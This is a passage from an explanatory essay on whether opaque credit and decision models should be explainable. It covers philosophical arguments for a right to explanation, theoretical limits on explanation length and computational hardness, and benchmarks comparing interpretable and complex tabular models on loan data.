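Even then, as Durán and Jongsma accept, having good reason to believe an algorithm's result does not justify acting on it in a particular way. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the algorithm and put safety first. Likewise, the bank may have excellent grounds for its figure of 14 per cent, but no record of accuracy can show that 10 per cent is the right cut-off.

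Maya Krishnan goes further and, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), disputes that there is an important black box problem at all. Buijsman reports her answers to three reasons for wanting interpretable models:

- Decision-makers need a justification for relying on a model. Krishnan replies, like Durán and Jongsma, that reliability provides one.
- Someone has to be able to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that the distribution of outcomes reveals it, and that developers can correct it without interpreting the model.
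- People have to reconcile the model's output with their own judgement. Krishnan replies that they need only know which features the model considered.

The US mortgage data partly support the reply about discrimination. Researchers found the racial gap in refusals without examining any lender's model, but the gap does not show which input produced it. The reply about reconciling judgements is a prediction about behaviour, which Buijsman doubts because lists of influential features have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

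### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, they observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. By this argument, if society accepts decisions from people whose stated reasons may be false, it cannot consistently reject a model for being opaque. New and Castro make a similar complaint about employers and CVs.

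People may give reasons that didn't drive their decisions, but those reasons can still be useful. If a loan officer writes "debts too high", the applicant can show a receipt for a debt she has paid off, and a supervisor can check whether the officer approved other people with the same debts. If they had only a score of 14 per cent, neither would know what to check.

Equal treatment could also mean requiring reasons from both people and machines, as US credit law does. Hatherley and colleagues note that the comparison with human minds is a good argument against banning opaque models, but it doesn't settle whether interpretable models are better.

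### Reasons for contesting and planning

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations even from accurate institutions. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers lost their jobs and could find no one to tell them why. Her argument has three premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" wherever they cannot avoid an institution with power over them. This means having a say in its rules, being able to plan around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness put right.
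2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, and only explanations protect it adequately.
3. Institutions can give such explanations at a tolerable cost.

Even if the bank could predict perfectly that the woman will default, she still wouldn't know what to change to become someone it would lend to, so accuracy doesn't resolve the point about planning.

Evidence of a problem is not always enough either. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected for a string of low-skill jobs after taking personality tests. He learned only that he had scored "red", and he learned that from a friend. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no such help, and they need to know why an employer thinks a test is relevant before they can say what is wrong with it.

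To limit the burden of explanation, Vredenburgh asks institutions to outline the rule, the reasons for it, and what people can generally do to get a better result, rather than give a full account of the calculation. Vredenburgh adds that experts should help people use this information free of charge. An Australian government algorithm wrongly issued welfare debt notices because it assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised this assumption, people with seasonal work could contest their notices without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case.

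Unlike that algorithm, whose rule fits in one sentence, a model made of a thousand boosted trees has no such rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests explaining complex models through simpler approximations, which helps only if the approximations are faithful. She would exclude opaque procedures altogether from high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold something people are entitled to, when those people have no chance to learn how to satisfy the rules.

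Critics dispute the premises about the need for explanations and their drawbacks. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right. Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations good enough for self-advocacy make decisions worse in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria while deciding. They would base duties to explain on legality, fairness and trust instead. Lending is less open-ended than choosing a chief executive, because the bank knows in advance that it wants repayment, even if it has to learn from data what predicts it.

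Robbins objects that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that in such cases ordinary automation would be enough. For loans, this is a reason to use a scorecard, not to stop explaining decisions.

### The people and procedures around the model

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, as defenders of accuracy hold, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the final decisions, because a person usually decides whether to follow the model. In one experiment he cites, people had advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time when judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

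People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those helped by a system with 85 per cent accuracy spent less time on the task and did worse than those helped by one with 75 per cent accuracy. These results come from particular tasks, but they show that a bank cannot infer the accuracy of its loan officers' decisions from the accuracy of the model they use. The results leave open whether explanations would have helped.

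Correcting mistakes is also part of the outcome. If the bank's file lists a debt that the woman knows she has paid off, she needs to see the data the bank used, not an explanation of the model. But if the data are right and she thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them, Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation.

He does not conclude that institutions should ban opaque models. He concedes that if one still produces better results once people have misused it and failed to correct its errors, the argument from outcomes favours it. His proposal is to avoid roles in which the model's output is the same as the final decision, or close to it, and he gives three examples of better ones:

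- **Sepsis:** the system suggests which tests would reduce doctors' uncertainty. Doctors make the diagnosis from test results that they understand.
- **Breast screening:** one radiologist and one AI system examine each mammogram independently, in place of two radiologists. If either sees a possible cancer, the patient goes for more tests. In a Swedish trial this saved work and found more cancers.
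- **Insurance:** the system pays claims that score high enough. An employee examines the rest without the system's help and can explain any rejection.

The insurance arrangement would suit the bank best. Its model could approve 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants and pass the other 4,000 to loan officers who do not see the scores. Every refused applicant would then get a reason from a person. But the officers would know that the model had not approved these applicants, which hints at their scores, and they might judge risk less well than the model. Checking 4,000 files is also expensive when the loans are small. Buijsman assumes that approvals need no explanation, which is truer of insurance claims than of loans, because approval harms a borrower who cannot repay.

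### Which premises evidence can settle

Several of the premises in this dispute are empirical:

| Premise | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|
| A model that is accurate on records improves results in use | Trials that compare outcomes with and without the model, counted separately for groups that the average could hide |
| Outcome data are enough to find discrimination | Audits of models into which researchers have built a known bias |
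| People combine a model's output sensibly with their own judgement | Experiments that score the final decisions of people who do the job |
| Explanations help people to correct mistakes | Comparisons of how many wrong decisions people overturn with and without reasons |
| Explainable models are less accurate | Simple and complex models run on the same data |

No experiment can settle whether the bank would owe the woman its reasons even if giving them changed no outcome. Vredenburgh thinks it would, because of people's standing in institutions they cannot avoid. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, would pursue the same goods by judging automated systems on their outcomes. The disagreement matters in practice mainly when giving reasons is burdensome, which depends on how much accuracy a lender loses by using a model it can explain and how hard a complex model is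 to explain.

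## Why complexity makes a model harder to explain

Stapp's grid is based on the assumption that a more complex model is harder to explain. This could be true because a faithful account of a complex model would be too long for anyone to follow, or because a short account exists but would take too long to find. Theorists have proved results about both possibilities, but these results are narrower than brief summaries of them suggest.

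### A shorter substitute must err somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that substitutes for the model f. Given the same inputs, g should produce the same outputs as f. An example would be a scorecard that imitates a bank's boosted trees.

Rao measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the function's output for every input. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one language to the other. K doesn't depend on the size of the file that stores the function, so a neural network with a million weights has a very small K if it has learned only the rule "refuse if debt payments exceed half of income".

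Suppose people can follow a substitute of at most k bits. The error of the best explanation is then

ε_f(k) = the smallest error E(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k

where E is either the average disagreement between f and g over the expected inputs or the largest disagreement on any possible input. Rao proves that a substitute simpler than the model must disagree with it somewhere:

1. Suppose g has a program shorter than K(f) bits and agrees with f on every input.
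2. That program then gives f's output for every input, so it is also a program for f.
3. By definition, no program for f is shorter than K(f) bits.
4. This is a contradiction, so g and f disagree on at least one input.

The proof guarantees only that a simpler explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input, and that input may never occur. Suppose a bank's model is a twelve-line scorecard plus a stray line of code that approves anyone who earns exactly £7,013,442.19. The scorecard alone is simpler than the model and wrong about that income, but it is a perfect explanation for everyone who is likely to apply.

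Rao also has a result about randomly chosen rules, with a much larger error. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million possible files, and a random rule approves or refuses each one by coin toss. Rao states that almost any explanation shorter than the full list of decisions is wrong about at least a quarter of the files. The counting argument in the proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the length of the full list, or roughly 189,000 bits, which is still far more than anyone could read. But a credit model that behaved like a random rule would be useless, because a model can predict new borrowers' behaviour only if similar people behave similarly.

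The theorem is hard to apply to a particular model because no procedure can compute K in general. A bank can show that a short, faithful substitute exists by producing one, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

### How the length grows with the number of inputs

Most models do change gradually, so Rao also considers smooth functions. Scale each of d inputs to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that moving a distance h changes the output by at most L × h. For a tolerated error δ, the shortest adequate explanation then has a length of at most the order of

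(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ)

The proof divides each input's range into bands and records one output for each combination of bands. With ten bands per input, two inputs give 100 combinations, five give 100,000, and ten give 10 billion.

This shows that a table of that size is enough, but not that a smaller explanation would fail. Rao offers a lower bound as confirmation that the exponential growth is unavoidable, stating that an explanation of k bits has an error of at least the order of L × 2^(−k/d). But solving for k gives a minimum length of about d × log₂(L/δ), which only doubles when the number of inputs doubles, so the bound does not confirm exponential growth. The bound also cannot hold for every smooth model, since a model that gives everyone the same score has a very short description.

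A standard counting argument shows that the size of a faithful substitute grows exponentially for some smooth models. If the estimated risk has a small bump in every combination of bands, and each bump points up or down independently of the others, a faithful substitute has to record every direction, which takes about one bit per combination.

The number of inputs to a credit model matters less than how they interact and vary together. An additive model with ten inputs and ten bands per input needs 100 numbers instead of 10 billion, because each input's effect doesn't depend on the others. If income, rent and spending mostly rise and fall together, applicants occupy only a small part of the space of possible files. Rao shows that the length of an explanation that is accurate on average then depends on the dimension of that smaller part. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 inputs that lie close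 to a 10-dimensional surface need explanations whose length grows with the exponent 10 instead of 1,000.

### Explaining one decision

An applicant rarely needs an explanation that matches the whole model. Rao defines a local explanation as one that has to match the model only within a radius r of one input, and argues that its length grows only with log(Lr/δ).

The proof works where the model's output barely changes. If estimated risk varies by less than one percentage point among files close to the refused woman's, then "about 14 per cent" describes the model there to within a point. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into small patches with a constant output in each, but counts only the bits that describe the patches, not their outputs. Even where the proof works, the description is of little use to the woman, because that figure doesn't explain the refusal and the income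 of £45,000 that would have changed the decision lies well outside the neighbourhood.

An explanation of one decision can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model. In an evenly split decision tree with 5,000 end points, an applicant's path involves only 12 or 13 questions. A counterfactual such as "An income of £45,000 would have been enough" is even shorter, and the bank can check it by running the model once. The theorem about substitutes does not apply to a counterfactual, because it is not meant to reproduce the model's other outputs.

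### The "regulatory impossibility" theorem

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error at the same time. Rao argues that people can follow explanations only up to some length, while unrestricted models can be arbitrarily complex. If a model is complex enough, any explanation people can follow must therefore contain some error. Rao adds that this error stops being negligible as the gap between the model's complexity and the explanation's grows.

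That last step does not follow. The bound behind it is the smallest possible change to a single output, however large the gap is. For a model that approves or refuses applications, the worst-case measure counts one wrong answer as a total failure, even if that answer concerns an income of exactly £7,013,442.19. The theorem does not show how often an explanation would mislead real applicants.

A law would conflict with the theorem if it required a substitute that people could understand and that matched the model on every possible input. None of the requirements Rao discusses goes that far. According to Rao, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires "sufficient transparency" for users to interpret a system's output. US Federal Reserve guidance and Singapore's principles for finance call for credit models that are both interpretable and accurate. Accuracy here means correctly predicting outcomes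 such as who defaults, whereas the theorem concerns how closely an explanation matches the model. US credit law requires a lender to give its reasons for refusing a particular applicant.

Rao's advice to regulators is more useful than the theorem. A requirement should specify which inputs an explanation has to cover, how much error is tolerable and what form it should take, all of which can differ by purpose. An explanation for the refused woman has to cover the changes she could make to her own file, while one for a regulator looking for discrimination has to cover the files of everyone who applies.

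### Three questions about one refusal

Even when a short, true explanation exists, someone has to find it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision. For simplicity, every input in their analysis is a yes or a no, and so is the output. They define three questions:

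- **Minimum change required:** can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a set of at most k facts about this person that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Counting completions:** if some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?

Suppose a small lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three criteria: an income of £45,000 or more, debt payments below a third of income, and an account at least five years old. A woman who meets only the last is refused.

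The minimum change is one criterion, because meeting either the income or the debt criterion would get her the loan. The smallest sufficient reason for the refusal has two parts, her income and her debts, because someone who fails both criteria can meet at most one of the three, however old the account is. Her income alone is not a sufficient reason, since a person who meets the other two criteria gets the loan. If only her low income is fixed, one of the four combinations of the other two criteria leads to approval, compared with three of the four if only her old account is fixed.

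Three yes-or-no criteria give eight possible files, so anyone can work through them on paper. Each added yes-or-no input doubles the work. If a proposed reason leaves 30 inputs free to vary, a computer checking it by brute force has to try 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. At a million cases a second, this takes 18 minutes. With 60 free inputs, it would take about 36,500 years.

### Which models offer a shortcut

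With a scorecard, a bank can check whether certain facts guarantee a refusal without trying every combination of the other inputs. It gives the applicant the best possible points on each of those inputs, and if the total still falls short, the facts guarantee a refusal. With 30 other inputs, this takes about 30 additions. With a decision tree, the bank crosses out the branches that contradict the facts. The facts guarantee a refusal if none of the remaining branches ends in approval.

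Neural networks have no such general shortcut. A typical unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. If yes is 1 and no is 0, one unit can compute "not x" as max(0, 1 − x), and another can compute "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1). By combining such units, a network can represent any logical formula. If the network approves exactly when the formula is true, then to check whether some facts guarantee refusal, we must determine whether any values of the other inputs could still make the formula true. This is one of the best-known hard problems in computer science.

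Barceló and colleagues obtained these results, where "efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
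| Counting completions | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, the quick check works for a counterexample instead. #P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions, which theorists believe is harder. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a neural network is as hard as the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a level above NP, because there are exponentially many candidates and even checking one is coNP-complete.

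Neural networks are never easier to analyze than trees or linear models, which supports the common view that they are harder to explain. Neither of those two is easier than the other overall, and the two hardness results for them are less serious than they look. For a tree, a bank can start with the facts on the applicant's path and drop them one at a time, keeping only those needed to guarantee the decision. This quickly gives a reason with no unnecessary facts, though a shorter one may exist. If a scorecard uses modest whole numbers of points, the bank can count completions by tallying how many combinations produce each total.

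The same paper shows that, for networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the minimum change is harder with 36 layers than with six, if a further assumption about complexity classes holds.

### Models built from readable parts

Some models are hard to explain even though people can read every part of them. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits an applicant decides the case. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a sufficient reason with no unnecessary parts is coNP-hard for rule lists, even if each rule has only a few conditions. If a rule refuses an applicant, it applies only because no earlier rule did, so a full reason also has to exclude all the earlier ones. The problem becomes manageable when the list has few rules.

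Boosted trees matter more for lending. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines models that combine the outputs of many smaller ones. For a single tree, it is efficient both to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision and to check whether a given set of features is enough to determine it. For a large collection of trees, the first task is NP-complete and the second is coNP-complete, as they are for a neural network. Making each tree smaller does not remove the difficulty, which comes from combining them.

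Using fewer trees makes explanations easier to compute, because the known methods go through combinations of end points, one from each tree. Five trees with 32 end points each give about 34 million combinations, which a computer can handle. A thousand such trees give a number with more than 1,500 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter. Their advice concerns only computation, and a loan officer might find a shallow tree easier to read than a deep one.

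Combining just two linear models can make it hard to find the smallest change that would alter a decision. Suppose a lender requires applicants to pass two scorecards that use the same points. One requires at least 500 points and the other allows at most 500, so an applicant passes only with exactly 500. Finding a combination of point values that adds up to exactly that total is an NP-complete problem when the values can be very large. The rule is unrealistic, but it shows that two models that are easy to read separately can be hard to explain when combined.

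An additive model combines one curve per input, and how hard it is to explain depends on the form of the inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each input has a short list of possible values, such as income bands, the minimum change and the smallest sufficient reason can be found efficiently. The bank can look up the highest and lowest point of every curve and add them. With continuous inputs, both can still be found efficiently if the curves are smooth, but finding them becomes hard if a neural network or a set of boosted trees produces each curve.

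A decision can also be harder to explain than the score behind it. SHAP averages the effect of an input over combinations of the others. Bassan and colleagues show that for smooth additive models this calculation is efficient for the score but #P-complete for the approve-or-refuse decision. Something similar holds for boosted trees if the calculation treats the inputs as independent. SHAP values add up across trees, so the bank can compute them for the total score one tree at a time, but this no longer works once a cut-off turns the score into a decision. The bank may therefore be able to compute an exact attribution efficiently for the 14 per cent but not for the refusal.

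### Questions about everyone

A regulator might ask whether recorded gender ever changes a decision. For one applicant, two runs of the model settle this. For all possible applicants the difficulty depends on the model, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, show. A tree is easy to check because a computer can compare its end points in pairs, and 5,000 end points give only about 12.5 million pairs. For a linear model the question is coNP-complete. If gender is worth three points, it matters only if some combination of the other inputs brings an applicant within three points of the cut-off, and there may be a vast number of combinations. (Modest whole-number points again make this easy.)

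Questions about how a model decides for everyone can also be easier to answer than questions about one person. Suppose a lender approves applicants who meet at least 15 of 30 criteria. If someone meets all 30, any 15 of them are just enough to guarantee approval, so the decision has about 155 million minimal sufficient reasons. But only one minimal set of inputs determines the decision for every applicant, and it contains all 30. Bassan and colleagues prove that such a set is always unique. For decision trees and neural networks, finding it is easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision, but for linear models it is harder.

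Because one decision can have many sufficient reasons, a requirement to state one lets the bank choose which the applicant hears. It could truthfully cite the 15 criteria it finds least embarrassing.

All these definitions cover every combination of inputs, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old who has held an account for 30 years. A fact that settles the decision for all real people may therefore not count as a sufficient reason. One remedy is to train a second model to screen out unrealistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that if the screening model is a neural network, explaining even a decision tree or a scorecard becomes as hard in the worst case as explaining a neural network. If a decision tree screens inputs for another tree, explaining the decision stays as easy as it is for a single tree. A bank that can state its exclusions in a few simple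 rules may avoid most of the added difficulty.

### How much the hardness results rule out

The results assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Almost all theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. More importantly for lenders, the results describe worst cases. They show that no method is fast for every network or every large collection of trees, but the bank's own model may not be among the difficult ones. Researchers also translate questions about tree ensembles into logic and give them to general-purpose solvers, which can exploit regularities that the worst cases lack. The problem does not arise for small models. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible files.

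A bank can also settle for an approximate answer. Counting completions exactly is #P-complete for a neural network, but estimating the share that leads to approval is simple. The sample-size formula for error rates also applies here, so about 18,450 random completions are enough for a margin of one percentage point. The estimate can miss rare exceptions. If one completion in 100,000 leads to approval, a sample of that size has an 83 per cent chance of containing none. Sampling also tests only a reason someone has already proposed. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding a minimal reason that makes the outcome highly probable, rather than certain, remains hard for tree ensembles and neural networks.

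An explanation that a computer can find efficiently may still be hard for a person to understand, and Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model with 10,000 inputs, but that reason may consist of 4,000 facts. By contrast, counting completions for a scorecard can be #P-complete when its weights are long decimals, even though anyone can read the scorecard and add up the points. The minimum change may also be useless to the applicant, because the definition treats holding an account for longer as no harder than reducing a debt.

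### Rules that are readable but make no sense

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas's *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for people to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why those rules should predict anything.

Suppose a bank refuses everyone who applies between two and four in the morning, because such borrowers defaulted more often in the past. A very short program can compute this rule, so no simpler model has to stand in for it. The minimum change that would avoid the refusal is to apply at noon, and the time on the form is a sufficient reason for it. But an applicant told this reason can't judge whether it is a good one. The hour might reflect financial distress, or the rule might mainly exclude nurses and warehouse staff who work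 nights. The low risk score for pneumonia patients with asthma was nonintuitive in the same way.

Selbst and Barocas argue that simplifying a model addresses only inscrutability. To judge a nonintuitive rule, people also need to know how its developers built the model, including which data they used, what they chose to predict and why they thought the result was sound. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions publish the reasons for a rule along with the rule, which would provide some of this information. The bank's night-time rule would count as simple on Stapp's grid, and for that box Stapp suggests only that "some explanation of the decision" may be worthwhile. The bank could follow that suggestion by naming the hour, without telling the applicant why it counted against her.

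## Benchmarks of simple models against complex ones

New and Castro argue that a lender that has to explain its decisions must settle for worse predictions. Rudin calls this a myth for data like loan files. Researchers can test the claim by training simple and complex models on the same records and scoring them on cases the models haven't seen. The gap in scores ranges from nothing to very large, depending on the data and which simple model they choose.

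### Old cases and new ones

Allowing a model to take more forms cannot worsen its best possible fit to past loans. Logistic regression, for instance, is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. The best additive model fits past loans at least as well as the best logistic regression, because it can keep the straight lines if bending them does not help. Adding terms that depend on two inputs at once, or on any number of them, cannot worsen the best fit either.

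A bank wants to predict how new borrowers will behave. Suppose that everyone in a group of applicants has a 14 per cent chance of default, and that nothing in their files shows who will default. A model that predicts repayment for all of them is wrong for 14 per cent of both past and new borrowers. A more flexible model could memorise every past outcome and predict that each new applicant will do what the most similar past borrower did. It makes no mistakes on past borrowers but is wrong for 24 per cent of new ones (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), because the differences it memorised were due to chance.

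A flexible model predicts more accurately than a simple one when the data contain a real pattern that the simple model cannot express and enough cases to distinguish that pattern from chance. A lender can find out whether this is true of its own data only by testing both models on new cases.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Data seldom single out one best model. Researchers use the name Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for all the models whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable:

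{ f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }, where f* is the most accurate model.

Cynthia Rudin's case against the trade-off rests largely on these sets. According to Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Rudin holds that the set for any task typically includes at least one simple, explainable model. If many models predict about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is readable. Rudin adds that developers can usually arrive at such a model by studying the data and building better inputs from it.

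This is a generalisation from experience. A large set may not contain a simple model, since it could consist of thousands of boosted-tree models that differ only in detail. Crook and colleagues accept much of Rudin's advice but doubt that it extends to images and language, where decades of work with hand-made inputs never produced adequate results. They also want developers to consider a project's resources, since searching for a simple model takes time.

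Equally accurate models can also decide the same person's case differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models are each wrong about 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 applicants. If their mistakes never coincide, they disagree about 2,000 people. One model is right about each of these people, but overall accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either model. If the bank replaces its boosted trees with an equally accurate scorecard, some applicants gain a loan and others lose one. An applicant refused by one model may have grounds for appeal if the other would have accepted them.

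### The older evidence

Early comparisons mostly favoured Rudin's view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, published more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of public datasets.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a later comparison on nearly 100 datasets, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70 per cent of them, a readable model was as accurate as an opaque one. The article also cites a loan-default model that an average bank customer could understand and that was under 1 per cent less accurate than its opaque equivalent. It adds that COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict future arrests, was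 no more accurate than a model that used only age and criminal history.

These results show that an opaque model doesn't always predict better. A lender would still need to check before choosing a simple model, because the simple model lost accuracy on about 30 per cent of the datasets. The complex models have also improved since then.

### Additive models

For tabular data, the strongest interpretable alternative to a complex model is usually an additive model, often the Explainable Boosting Machine. It builds a curve for each input from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs.

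Most of these comparisons report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For loans, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) lists results for the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model, and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, taken from the EBM software's own documentation. The two scored almost the same at predicting high incomes (0.928 for the EBM and 0.927 for XGBoost) and card fraud (0.981 each), and the EBM scored higher on heart disease (0.898 against 0.851). When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the heart-disease test themselves, the EBM scored 0.887.

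Koike (2026), in *BAM*, shows that how well simple models do against complex ones depends heavily on the task. The table gives some of the results, including those for Koike's own model, which adds up 15 smooth functions, each shaped like a hill or a valley and taking at most two inputs.

| Task and measure | Linear model | One curve per input | Curves and pairs | Koike's 15 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
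| Bike rentals, typical error (lower is better) | 142 | 100 | 49 | 66 |
| Californian house prices, typical error (lower is better) | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| High income, AUC (higher is better) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes, AUC (higher is better) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

Adding terms for pairs of inputs to an additive model halves its error on bike rentals, probably because the inputs interact strongly. Rentals at eight in the morning are high on working days and low on Sundays, and separate curves for the hour and the day cannot express that. For diabetes, a linear model does almost as well as any other. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that outcomes that depend on many inputs in combination would be even harder for additive models to predict.

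Koike proposes the simpler terms because the usual pairwise terms have such irregular shapes that practitioners cannot meaningfully interpret them. If that is right, some of the accuracy that researchers credit to readable models comes from models that few people can read. Replacing the irregular terms with smooth ones raises the error on bike rentals from 49 to 66, and on diabetes the smooth version does no better than the linear model.

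*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The ranking was fairly clear for numerical outcomes, with additive models near the top. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the best method varied by dataset, and a dataset's measurable characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a lender has to try several.

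### Credit data and pretrained models

Since about 2023, boosted trees have competed with models pretrained on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A bank gives such a model its past loans and their outcomes along with the new applications, and the model returns estimates without further training. These models are large neural networks, so they are at least as opaque as boosted trees.

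*TabAbax* (2026) includes an October 2026 leaderboard that compares 41 methods on 142 datasets using Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means that a method should win about ten times out of eleven (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The best pretrained model had about 1,430 points, well-tuned boosted trees (LightGBM) 1,150 and a well-tuned linear model 908. The boosted trees should therefore beat the linear model on about 80 per cent of datasets and lose to the best pretrained model on about 83 per cent.

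Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but many of the wins could be tiny. The leaderboard also shows that, on average, the best method for each dataset had an error 17 per cent lower than the boosted trees' and 29 per cent lower than the linear model's.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for lending. It compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets with default rates from 6.7 to 40 per cent. Average AUC was 0.715 for logistic regression, 0.750 for the best boosted trees (CatBoost) and 0.764 for the pretrained model TabPFN-3.

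The advantage of boosted trees shrank when data were scarce, as expected from the argument about luck. With 750 loans, they scored 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. In another experiment, Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters from six large datasets. When 15 per cent of borrowers defaulted, boosted trees scored 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. At a default rate of 0.25 per cent, boosted trees fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression at 0.689. TabPFN-3 scored 0.718 at the lower rate, which suggests that patterns from its pretraining make up for some of the missing defaulters.

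TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than logistic regression, but it underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Logistic regression's average estimate was within 0.1 points of the actual default rate when averaged over the datasets. A bank that lends only to applicants with an estimated default risk below 10 per cent would approve too many people using TabPFN-3 unless it corrected the estimates, which it could do with standard methods.

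Neither the leaderboard nor the credit study includes an additive model, so any estimate of how one would perform on loans is a guess. If additive models match boosted trees on loans, as they do on several other datasets, a bank that required an additive model would get an AUC about 0.014 lower than with the best pretrained model.

### What a gap in AUC means for a loan

An AUC difference of 0.035 means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the boosted trees rank about 35 more correctly than logistic regression does.

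Figures on correct and false alarms from the same study make this more concrete. For each model, Baesens and colleagues chose the cut-off that best balanced catching defaulters against raising false alarms. Applying their average rates to 10,000 borrowers, of whom 2,210 default, gives roughly these numbers:

| Model | Defaulters flagged (of 2,210) | Sound borrowers flagged (of 7,790) |
|---|---|---|
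| Logistic regression | 1,430 | 2,370 |
| Boosted trees | 1,450 | 1,840 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,490 | 1,750 |

These figures are approximate, because averages over 14 datasets do not describe any one lender, and a bank would set its cut-off by profit. A bank that moved from logistic regression to boosted trees would refuse about 530 fewer sound borrowers and catch slightly more defaulters. If it earns £100 on each sound loan, lending to those borrowers would bring in about £53,000. For a small lender, that could be less than the cost of building, checking and explaining the more complex model.

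Applicants also have a stake in accuracy. The 530 people would presumably rather have the loan than a clear reason for not getting it. This is the best argument for tolerating complexity in lending, but it holds only if the complex model is more accurate than the best readable model, not just the simplest one. It must also be more accurate for refused applicants, whose outcomes are missing from most loan records.

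### Kidneys: readable rules where they suffice

A lender can use different kinds of model for different cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed arrangement on kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, where nearly 30 per cent of recovered kidneys are never transplanted.

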